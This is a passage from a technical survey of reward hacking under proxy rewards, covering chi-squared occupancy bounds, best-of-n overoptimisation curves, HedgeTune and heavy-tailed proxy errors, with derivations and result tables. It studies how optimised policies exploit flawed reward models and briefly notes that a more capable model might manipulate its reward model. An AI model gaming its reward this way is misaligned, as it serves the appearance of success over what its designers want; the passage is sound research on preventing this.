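A proxy that is reliable on the reference policy's behaviour should stay fairly reliable as long as the new policy behaves similarly. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the shift in behaviour with the chi-squared divergence. Let η and η_ref be the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference policy, scaled so that their entries add up to one. Then

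χ² = Σₛ,ₐ [η(s, a) − η_ref(s, a)]² / η_ref(s, a)

χ² divides by the reference policy's probabilities, so it becomes large when a policy moves into behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If a policy is restricted to behaviour that the reference policy produces a tenth of the time, with the proportions within it unchanged, χ² is 9. For a hundredth of the time, χ² is 99. If the new policy does something that the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite.

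Let G₀ be the gain in true return over the reference policy, in units of σ₀, and G₁ the gain in proxy return, in units of σ₁. (Returns here carry the same factor of 1 − γ as the occupancy measures.) The bound follows in four steps:

1. Let Z₀ and Z₁ be the two rewards after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Let L be the ratio η/η_ref. Each gain is then an average over the reference policy's behaviour: G₀ = E_ref[(L − 1) Z₀] and G₁ = E_ref[(L − 1) Z₁].
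2. The combination Z₁ − rZ₀ has variance 1 − 2r² + r², or 1 − r².
3. The average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The root mean square of L − 1 is √χ², so G₁ − rG₀ is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ².
4. Rearranging gives

G₀ ≥ [ G₁ − √(1 − r²) · √χ² ] / r

A designer can therefore maximise the proxy return minus a penalty of σ₁ √(1 − r²) · √χ². If this penalised return exceeds the reference policy's proxy return, the true return has risen too. The bound also limits regret, because the new policy's regret is the reference policy's regret minus the improvement in true return.

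Laidlaw and colleagues show that the bound does not favour poor proxies, even though it divides by r. Its right-hand side can never exceed √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which shrinks as r does.

This penalty differs from the usual one for language models, which limits how far the probabilities of actions drift from those of the original model. In tasks with many steps, small changes to actions can add up. If a glucose policy gives slightly less insulin each time, its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose level ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can provide a bound like theirs. The two kinds of penalty are the same when a task consists of a single response to a prompt.

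These are the median true returns over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose:

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy optimised, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Kullback–Leibler penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
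| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty made the biggest difference in the glucose task, where it recovered most of the available improvement and the action penalty recovered none. For the language model, the two penalties differed by less than the spread between runs. Using occupancy seems to matter more than using chi-squared, since a Kullback–Leibler penalty on occupancy reached −48.9 in the glucose task. The tomato task is an exception, where the same penalty reached 6.86.

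The comparison makes every method that uses a penalty look better than it would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true return. A designer who can't measure the true return couldn't identify that strength.

### The tightest bound that r allows

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use Lagrange multipliers to find the worst true reward for a given policy among all those that have correlation r with the proxy. Splitting two quantities into parts gives the same answer more quickly.

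The true reward splits into a part that follows the proxy and a part W that is uncorrelated with it:

Z₀ = r Z₁ + √(1 − r²) · W

W has mean 0 and variance 1, and the designer knows nothing else about it. The shift in behaviour splits in the same way:

L − 1 = G₁ Z₁ + S

S is the part of the shift that is unrelated to the proxy. Since the mean square of L − 1 is χ², the mean square of S is χ² − G₁². The true gain is the average of (L − 1) Z₀, and the cross terms vanish, which leaves r G₁ + √(1 − r²) · E_ref[S W]. The last average is lowest when W points exactly against S, so

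G₀ ≥ r G₁ − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G₁²)

Some reward with correlation r attains this value, so no better guarantee is possible from r, G₁ and χ² alone.

Karwowski and colleagues use an objective of the same form to choose the policy with the best worst-case return over all rewards within an angle θ of the proxy. If a policy has moved D₁ along the proxy and D₂ at right angles to it, its guaranteed gain is cos θ · D₁ − sin θ · D₂. In the present bound, r replaces cos θ, G₁ replaces D₁ and √(χ² − G₁²) replaces D₂. The two approaches weight states and actions differently. The correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the two rewards after subtracting each reward's mean and multiplying each entry by √η_ref. To match, each entry of the shift in occupancy must be divided by √η_ref. Reward errors on common behaviour therefore count for more, and moves into rare behaviour count as longer.

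This geometry also shows how the two bounds compare. Let θ now be the angle with cosine r, and φ the angle between the policy's shift and the proxy, both under this weighting. Liu and colleagues' bound is √χ² · cos(θ + φ). A little trigonometry shows that it is never below the bound by Laidlaw and colleagues, and for weak proxies it can be about twice as high. However, both are positive under exactly the same condition:

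G₁ / √χ² > √(1 − r²)

The tighter bound therefore guarantees larger improvements, but only for policies that the older bound also certifies. The condition is also Karwowski and colleagues' stopping test, but with the new weighting and applied to the whole move from the reference policy instead of a single step.

The condition becomes harder to meet as optimisation pressure grows. Suppose a language model's responses have normally distributed proxy scores and we keep the highest-scoring of n. Then χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which grows much faster than the square of the proxy gain. To certify an improvement, r must exceed 0.67 when n is 10, 0.93 when n is 100, and 0.99 when n is 1,000.

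### Proxies P and Q again

In the running example, suppose the reference policy chooses at random. Its occupancy measure is (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05), in the order A1, A2, B1, B2. As before, we subtract the average in each situation from each reward. The true reward's standard deviation is then 0.5, P's is 0.165 and Q's is 0.475. Fully optimising either proxy doubles the frequency of one action in each situation and removes the other, so L − 1 is always 1 or −1 and χ² is 1.

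| | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the plain angle | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Correlation r | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Proxy gain at full optimisation | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | −14.0 | +0.65 |
| Bound of Liu and colleagues | −0.80 | +0.80 |
| Actual change in true return | −0.80 | +0.80 |

All gains are in standard deviations. The actual changes are from 0.5 to 0.1 for P and from 0.5 to 0.9 for Q. The tighter bound predicts both exactly because the example has only two dimensions. For each proxy, only two standardised rewards have the right correlation, and the true reward happens to be the worse one. The older bound allows a loss of 14 standard deviations for P, although no reward could lose more than one when χ² is 1.

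Unlike the plain angle, r clearly separates the two proxies, as the EPIC distance did when the sample came from a random policy.

Under both P and Q, maximising the tighter bound gives a higher true return than fully optimising the proxy, and a higher one than the reference policy's 0.5. Under P, the resulting policy takes action 1 every time in B and 45% of the time in A, for a true return of 0.505, only 0.005 above the reference policy. Under Q, it takes action 1 every time in A and 45% of the time in B, for a true return of 0.945.

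The bound also reflects the proxy's error in the earlier example with 100 actions, where the worst action has the highest proxy value. With a uniform reference policy, r is 0.94, the same as for Q. But always choosing that action raises χ² to 99, and the bound falls to −1.71 standard deviations, which is the exact loss. If the policy instead chooses evenly among the ten actions with the highest proxy values, χ² is 9 and the bound guarantees an increase in true return of at least 0.17. The actual increase is 0.36. A correlation of 0.94 is therefore enough to fully optimise Q but not this proxy, because this proxy's optimal policy is much further from the reference policy than Q's is.

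### Training against the worst reward

Liu and colleagues turned their bound into a training objective and compared it with Laidlaw and colleagues' method on the same five tasks. Neither method can compute the ratio L directly, so both train a second neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and derive L from its output.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes | Language model |
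|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return, reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
| True return, older method | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| True return, max-min method | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Worst-case gain, older method | −19,600 | −5.3 million | −27.5 | −1.51 | −1.84 |
| Worst-case gain, max-min method | −268 | −63 | −1.71 | −1.37 | −0.10 |

The worst-case gains are again in standard deviations. The new method has the better worst-case gain in every task, often by a huge margin, but the older method has the higher true return in three of the five. In the pandemic task, it ended with a lower true return than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

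All of these worst-case values are negative, although Liu and colleagues emphasise that they improved. The reference policy has a worst-case gain of zero because it involves no shift, so a training run that actually maximised the objective could never end below zero. By their own criterion, all ten policies are worse than no training. The rises in true return show that the penalties work in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any of these rises.

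Estimating L is part of the problem. Liu and colleagues found that, in the older method's original code, the second network's loss in the traffic task stayed near 1.4, the value random guessing would produce. This raises doubts about whether the earlier results came from the chi-squared penalty as the theory describes it. Liu and colleagues trained the network for much longer, but they also prove an error bound that shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

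Another reason is that the very large set of possible true rewards includes many that no designer would intend. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a variant in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. If the true reward uses only the features in the proxy, the guarantee becomes positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. If it uses the features of the actual true reward, some of which the proxy omits, the values fall to −0.12 and −0.17. The positive guarantees therefore depend on the proxy including every feature that matters.

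### A correlation that shaping can change

Potential shaping changes the correlation r but not the projected angle. Suppose we add 10 to the true reward and to P for both actions in situation B. This changes no comparison between policies, but it raises the correlation for P from 0.03 to 0.99, because both rewards are now much higher in B than in A.

The tighter bound still holds: fully optimising P now loses at most 0.43 of true return, and the actual loss is 0.40. But a designer who saw only the correlation of 0.99 would think P was an excellent proxy. Correlation can mislead in the same way with language models, because some prompts are easier to answer well than others. Two reward models that agree on which prompts are easy will correlate, even if they disagree about which response to a given prompt is better.

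Shaping also explains a discouraging result by Laidlaw and colleagues. They prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there is a task where some policy improves on the reference policy under both rewards, but their bound never rises above zero. In their construction for r up to 0.5, the policy can affect the reward only by choosing between two actions in one situation. The low correlation comes entirely from differences between situations, which the policy can't influence. Once we subtract the reference policy's average reward in each situation, r is 1 and the bound certifies the improvement.

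It therefore makes sense to centre both rewards before measuring r. In tasks with many steps, value-adjusted levelling does this if it uses the reference policy's own values, because it then gives every state an average of zero under the reference policy without changing any gain in return.

### Behaviour that the reference policy never shows

Both bounds apply only if the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does. Liu and colleagues point out that the true reward for any other behaviour can be arbitrarily bad. They left such behaviour out of their worst-case gains and reported its frequency separately. In the traffic task, it made up about 0.04% of the older method's behaviour and none of the max-min method's.

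A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every response some probability, so the condition formally holds. This helps little in practice, because the divergence can be extremely large for responses that the original model would almost never produce.

The bounds therefore address the objection about generalisation only by penalising unfamiliar behaviour. They can't distinguish a harmful novelty, such as blocking an on-ramp, from a useful one that no human driver has tried. If improving on the reference policy requires doing something new, the bounds can't certify any policy as better.

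The designer also has to know r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose trained policy had the best worst-case gain. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This procedure tunes the training method but provides no evidence about the actual correlation. If the actual correlation is lower than the assumed one, the guarantee can fail.

As an alternative, they suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and using the lower end of a confidence interval for r. For Q, 100 labels would typically give a 95% interval of about 0.91 to 0.96. Using 0.91 lowers the guaranteed gain only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.75 standard deviations. For P, it would take more than 4,000 labels just to show that the correlation is positive.

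Such intervals can be badly wrong when errors are rare. In the example with 100 actions, a sample of 100 labels has a 37% chance of missing the overrated action. If it does, the estimated correlation is exactly 1, the penalty disappears, and the designer would fully optimise the proxy.

### Buying feedback where the proxy is doubtful

A designer who can obtain more judgements of true reward can choose where to collect them. The derivation of the tighter bound shows where they would help most, because all the uncertainty lies in W, the part of the true reward that the proxy doesn't determine. For P, 92% of the variance of W lies in situation A. Asking a few questions about the two actions in A would reveal that the proxy has them in the wrong order, whereas asking about B would mostly confirm what the proxy already gets right.

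Liu and colleagues propose something similar for their variant with known features. The weights of the worst-case reward indicate which features a policy leaves most exposed, and a designer could ask people, or a stronger model, about those. Their traffic results show that this diagnosis isn't yet reliable. During training, the worst-case reward put most weight on acceleration and almost none on the distance between cars, but in the final evaluation it put little on acceleration and a great deal on distance.

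*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback* (October 2025) keeps the designer's proxy and adds a correction learned from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. The method chooses which trajectories to show so as to find the transitions where the proxy is wrong. A proxy that is disastrous when fully optimised may need correcting on only a few transitions. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that the method's total regret during learning matches that of earlier preference-based methods up to a constant factor. On reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer preferences to train good policies than methods that learned a reward from scratch.

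The theorem shows that starting from a flawed proxy does no lasting harm. It does not show that doing so helps, because methods without a proxy have the same guarantee up to a constant. The evidence for the savings comes from the experiments. Unlike the bounds based on r, this approach lets people approve behaviour that the reference policy never shows, once the system has tried it. It therefore needs a setting in which trying harmful behaviour a few times is acceptable, such as a simulator.

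## Predicting the peak in language models

The chi-squared bound can certify that a policy improves on the reference policy, but it doesn't predict where the true reward will peak. Researchers have tried to predict the peak directly for language models. Nobody can list every response that a model might give, so the predictions rely on samples, past runs or assumptions about the proxy's errors.

### Reward models, best-of-n sampling and divergence

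The proxy is usually a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person or a stronger model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The standard assumption is that response y beats response y′ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

and training adjusts the scores r to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

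Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, leaving the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives high-scoring responses on the first attempt.

For both methods, researchers measure optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised policy π from the starting model π₀:

K = Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

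The sum runs over responses y, and K is the average over prompts. With natural logarithms, K is measured in nats. If a policy gives only responses that together make up 1% of the starting model's output, and keeps their relative frequencies the same, K is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

For best-of-n sampling, K depends only on n. Replace each proxy score by its percentile u among the starting model's responses, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n percentiles has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

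K = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If scores can tie, the formula is an upper bound.

### Curves fitted to past runs

The best-known description of the peak is empirical. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by treating a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score, setting the starting model's score to zero. With d = √K, two curves fitted the results:

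- best-of-n sampling: R = d (α − β d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Setting the derivative of each curve to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n sampling, α − 2βd = 0, so

d = α / (2β)

and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gain there is β · exp(α/β − 1). Past the peak, the gain falls back to zero at twice the peak's d for best-of-n sampling and at e times the peak's d for reinforcement learning. In terms of K, these points are 4 and 7.4 times as far as the peak.

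A small error in the constants loses little of the peak gain. If a designer overestimates α/β by 10%, the best-of-n peak appears 10% too far out in d, and stopping there loses 1% of the peak gain. For reinforcement learning with a true α/β of 3, the same error puts the stopping point 35% too far out and loses 5.5% of the peak gain. The number of samples is much more sensitive to the error. If the best-of-n peak is at d = 2, the best n is about 147, but overestimating d by 10% raises it to about 343.

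Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The curve's constants varied smoothly with the proxy's size, and the gold score peaked at almost the same K for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. For these methods, the curve predicted win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic curve.

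The curves still describe runs that have already happened. A designer with a new proxy doesn't know α and β, and to estimate them must either optimise that proxy and measure the gold scores or assume that it follows the trend of earlier proxies. No theorem derives the curves from a property of the proxy, so they don't limit how early a new run might peak. The reinforcement learning curve also can't be right for very small K, because its slope at zero is infinite.

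A divergence budget for one method also does not carry over to another. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to reach its peak and to fall from it. A policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, which raises K without changing either score. Gao and colleagues also advise caution in extrapolating, since a more capable model might actively manipulate its reward model, which theirs could not do.

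Gao and colleagues use the fitted curve to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimisation. If a run covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each and the same α and β throughout, the gain becomes d(α − β log d + β log k). The peak is then k times as far out and k times as high. The peak can't keep growing with k indefinitely, and they expect the formula to fail once the stages become too short.

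### When the true reward turns only once

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to derive the shape of the curve instead of fitting it. Let r(u) be the average true reward of responses at proxy percentile u. The average true reward under best-of-n sampling is then

f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Their theorem covers any method with a single pressure setting θ that produces percentiles with density p(u; θ). It has three conditions:

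- For any two settings, the ratio of the density at the higher setting to the density at the lower one strictly increases with u. More pressure therefore always shifts weight towards higher proxy scores.
- The derivative of log p(u; θ) with respect to θ is continuous and strictly increasing in u.
- The true reward is bounded and never negative. (Adding a constant to a bounded reward achieves the latter.)

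By the theorem, the average true reward is then either monotone in θ or has exactly one turning point. Best-of-n sampling meets the first two conditions, because the ratio of densities is (n₂/n₁) · u^(n₂−n₁) and the derivative is 1/n + log u. This would leave only the four shapes from the opening section: steady improvement, immediate decline, or a single turn in either direction.

In the running example, if the model starts by choosing at random, best-of-n sampling under proxy P gives a true return of 0.1 + 0.8/2ⁿ, which falls from 0.5 at n = 1 to 0.3 at n = 2 and approaches 0.1 as n grows. Under proxy Q, the true return is 0.9 − 0.8/2ⁿ, which rises towards 0.9. Both proxies produced an interior peak under steepest ascent. Neither does here, because best-of-n sampling puts the same pressure on both situations.

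Khalaf and colleagues illustrate a peak with a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to have a maximum of 1. Its average under best-of-n sampling is proportional to n / [(n + 12)(n + 13)]. This average rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12 and n = 13, then falls to 0.27 by n = 100.

**A counterexample.** The stated conditions don't guarantee a single turning point. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th proxy percentiles and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. It is bounded and non-negative, and

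f(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and then climbs towards 1.

The error is in how the proof uses a theorem by Samuel Karlin. That theorem limits how often an integral of a fixed function against the density can change sign as θ varies. The proof applies it to r(u) multiplied by the derivative of log p(u; θ), which for best-of-n sampling is r(u) · (1/n + log u). This function changes with n, so Karlin's theorem doesn't apply.

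We can repair the result for best-of-n sampling with a condition on r. If r is smooth, integrating by parts and then differentiating gives

f′(n) = ∫ r′(u) · (−log u) · uⁿ du

where only uⁿ depends on n. Suppose r rises up to some percentile u₀ and falls after it. Dividing the integral by u₀ⁿ doesn't change its sign. As n grows, (u/u₀)ⁿ then shrinks below u₀, where r′ is positive, and grows above u₀, where r′ is negative. The integral can therefore change sign only once, from positive to negative. The same argument with signs reversed covers an r that falls and then rises. So the true reward turns at most once under best-of-n sampling if the average true reward, taken in order of proxy score, turns at most once.

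A designer can check this condition by sorting scored responses by proxy score and looking at the trend in true reward. The condition is plausible for a proxy that is accurate on ordinary responses and wrong only at the highest scores, but not for one with several unrelated flaws.

Khalaf and colleagues also give a rule for telling the four shapes apart from the slope of r at the lowest and highest percentiles. The slope at the top does determine what happens for very large n. The slope at the bottom doesn't determine what happens first. Their own example has a slope of zero at the bottom and a negative slope at the top, which their rule classifies as immediate decline, although the true reward more than triples before it falls. A correct test for the first step is

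f(2) − f(1) = 2 · Cov(r(u), u)

A second sample therefore helps exactly when true reward and proxy percentile are positively correlated among the starting model's responses.

### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues turn their theorem into an algorithm called HedgeTune, which needs a sample of responses scored by both rewards. For best-of-n sampling it works as follows:

1. Draw responses from the starting model and obtain a proxy score and a true score for each.
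2. Replace the proxy scores by their percentiles u.
3. For any n, estimate the slope of f by summing r(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ over the sample.
4. Use a standard root-finding method to locate the n at which this sum is zero, and round it to a whole number.

The algorithm doesn't need the language model's probabilities. The true scores can come from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. The algorithm then predicts the peak of that model's score.

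If the curve has several turning points, the root may be at a trough. In the counterexample above, the slope is also zero near n = 45, where the true reward is close to its minimum. A safer method is to use the same sample to estimate f(n) itself for every feasible n and choose the n with the highest estimate.

Rare errors are harder to handle. In the earlier example with 100 actions, where the proxy overrates the worst one, the true reward under best-of-n sampling rises from 0.495 to 0.82 at n = 9 and falls to 0.36 by n = 100. If the sample used to estimate this curve misses the overrated action, the estimated curve has no peak, and the designer would choose the largest n that the available compute allows.

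In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top responses, where they reversed the order. They also tested soft best-of-n sampling, which chooses among the n responses at random but favours those with higher proxy scores. They measured true reward as the chance of beating a random response by at least 10%. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, the tuned soft version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n sampling from around n = 50 onwards.

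The second experiment used proxies that went wrong without deliberate tampering: reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, in some cases with 25% label noise. When the true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. Some proxies were so poor that any optimisation lowered the true reward, and the best setting for soft best-of-n sampling left the starting model unchanged. The data covered 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, or about ten million true scores, far more than human judges could provide.

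### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

A designer who has no true scores at all still knows how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the true gain from this number. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The designer has M comparisons, chosen without knowing the rewards or the prompt. Whatever the proxy and the training method, a policy within K nats of the starting model then satisfies

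gain ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof bounds the gain in two ways:

1. The starting model chooses without knowing the rewards, so the reward of its choice has a tail no heavier than a normal distribution's. For any positive t, a standard inequality for the Kullback–Leibler divergence then limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t gives σ√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data carry no information about any other response. The gain is therefore at most the expected maximum of about 2pM normal variables, which is no more than σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

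Suppose a developer has 300,000 comparisons and 1% of responses are relevant to a typical prompt. Then 2pM is 6,000 and its logarithm is 8.7, so the gain can't exceed 4.2 standard deviations. A budget above 8.7 nats doesn't raise this limit. For best-of-n sampling, 8.7 nats corresponds to about 16,000 samples. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 12%, to 4.7 standard deviations.

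Aouad and colleagues also construct comparisons and a proxy whose gain is at least a constant times σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The second term is 2.0 in this example, so it is unclear from the theory whether budgets between 2.0 and 8.7 nats (20 to 16,000 samples in best-of-n) are worthwhile. They describe the two bounds as within a factor of √2 of each other. This holds in the limit of very many comparisons with p fixed, but here the two square roots differ by a factor of 2.1.

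The theorem bounds the gain but doesn't show when true reward starts to fall. Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget of about log(pM) and warn that a larger one risks overoptimisation, but true reward doesn't fall in their construction. The proxy there is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so the expected true gain always equals the proxy gain, and a larger budget can't lower it. Real reward models are less well calibrated, so true reward may peak long before the budget reaches log(pM).

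The experiments accordingly test the height of the peak and not its position. Reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For each reward model, the researchers used gold scores to find the best n up to 8,192 and recorded the gain there. They then fitted a + b · g(M) for several functions g. These are the shares of variance explained (R²) for the smallest model with best-of-n sampling:

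| Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| With noise | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

The results clearly show that the benefit of additional data grows very slowly. They hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M, because over this range one is almost a linear function of the other. However, √(log M) fitted significantly better with the two larger models and noise-free labels.

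### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

Limiting K protects the true reward only if extreme errors in the proxy are rare enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as the true reward plus an error and study how this protection depends on the error's tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0.

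If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, a policy can raise its average enormously at almost no cost in divergence. The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of responses that score above t to c/t. These responses add at least about c to the average proxy reward. If the starting model exceeds t with probability T(t), the cost is roughly

(c/t) · log( 1 / T(t) )

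For a heavy tail, log(1/T(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. For example, if T(t) is 1/t³, t is one million and c is 10, the policy gives an extreme response once in 100,000 cases. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the average could rise by at most 0.024 for the same divergence.

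If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with such a small divergence has nearly the same average true reward as before, so nearly all the gain in proxy reward is error. Every positive budget K allows such policies, so no choice of K is safe on its own. The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the divergence and the proxy reward grow together when training uses an ordinary penalty. They note that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents the problem, although clipping the reward may distort a task such as share trading, where rare large gains and losses matter.

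At the other extreme, the true reward may never peak. Gao and colleagues also show that if the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain, so it rises as long as the proxy does. More generally, Kwa and colleagues state that if the true reward is unbounded and independent of the error, and both are light-tailed, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

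The last condition is too weak. An error that exceeds t with probability e^(−t) counts as light-tailed under the paper's definition. Selecting responses with errors above t raises the proxy reward by t and adds t nats of KL divergence. If the penalty per nat is less than one unit of proxy reward, the penalised objective grows without limit as t increases, while the true reward stays the same. The result needs tails that fall faster than every exponential, which is roughly what the paper's parallel theorem about selecting responses above a proxy threshold requires.

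It also matters whether the error is independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so high proxy scores come mostly from mediocre responses with large errors. As the proxy threshold rises, the average V of responses above it rises to about 0.74, falls to about 0.32 and then rises again towards 1. The limit is 1, rather than 0 as the paper states, because responses with V near 1 need the smallest error to pass. So even light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of true reward can produce more than one turning point.

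To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores also found no way to raise the reward much with little KL divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed a heavy tail. If the errors are light-tailed, the declines that Gao and colleagues observed probably occurred because the error depends on the true reward.

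### Very large outcome spaces

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches its negative result by another route, from the amount of information that a safe proxy must contain. Let a be the highest chance that any single outcome is achievable for a capable agent that aims for it. If full optimisation of the proxy is to keep the average true reward above a safety threshold v, the proxy must carry at least

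D(v, w) / a

bits of information about the true reward. D(v, w) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between two coin flips that succeed with probabilities v and w. The number w is the mean true reward from optimising an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation.

With v = 0.5 and w = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If each outcome has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 billion comparisons, more than 13,000 times the 300,000 in the earlier example.

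The basic theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. An extension allows groups of outcomes with equal rewards, but the argument then works only if even a whole group is unlikely to be achievable. The result also depends on uncertainty about the world. For a fixed prompt, a language model can produce any response, so a is 1 and the bound is only 4 bits. The result is therefore more relevant to agents whose actions have uncertain consequences than to chatbots that answer a single question.

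Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only unlimited optimisation. Under Goldilocks' Law, from the same paper, a limited optimisation budget may still be useful, but the law doesn't specify its size.

### Bounding the proxy's overestimate

A bound on the size of the proxy's errors gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. Let the error be the proxy reward minus the true reward, and suppose it always lies within an interval of width W. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows that moving K nats from the starting model changes the average error by at most W√(K/2). The average of a quantity with range W can change by at most W times the total variation distance between the two policies, and Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(K/2). It follows that

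true gain ≥ proxy gain − W √(K/2)

This holds for reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling and changes to a prompt, as long as K measures the change in the model's behaviour. Limiting the number of words edited in a prompt isn't enough, because a one-line instruction can change behaviour a lot.

The paper's numerical example shows how loose the bound can be. A model has five possible responses:

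| Response | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| True reward | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1 |

Under best-of-n sampling, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8, then falls to 0.29 at n = 100 and eventually to 0.1. The error ranges from −0.1 to 0.9, so W is 1. At n = 8 the divergence is 1.11 nats. Under the bound, the overestimate could grow by up to 0.75, but it grows by only 0.11. The proxy reward rises by 0.48, so the bound implies only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.27. It actually rises by 0.37.

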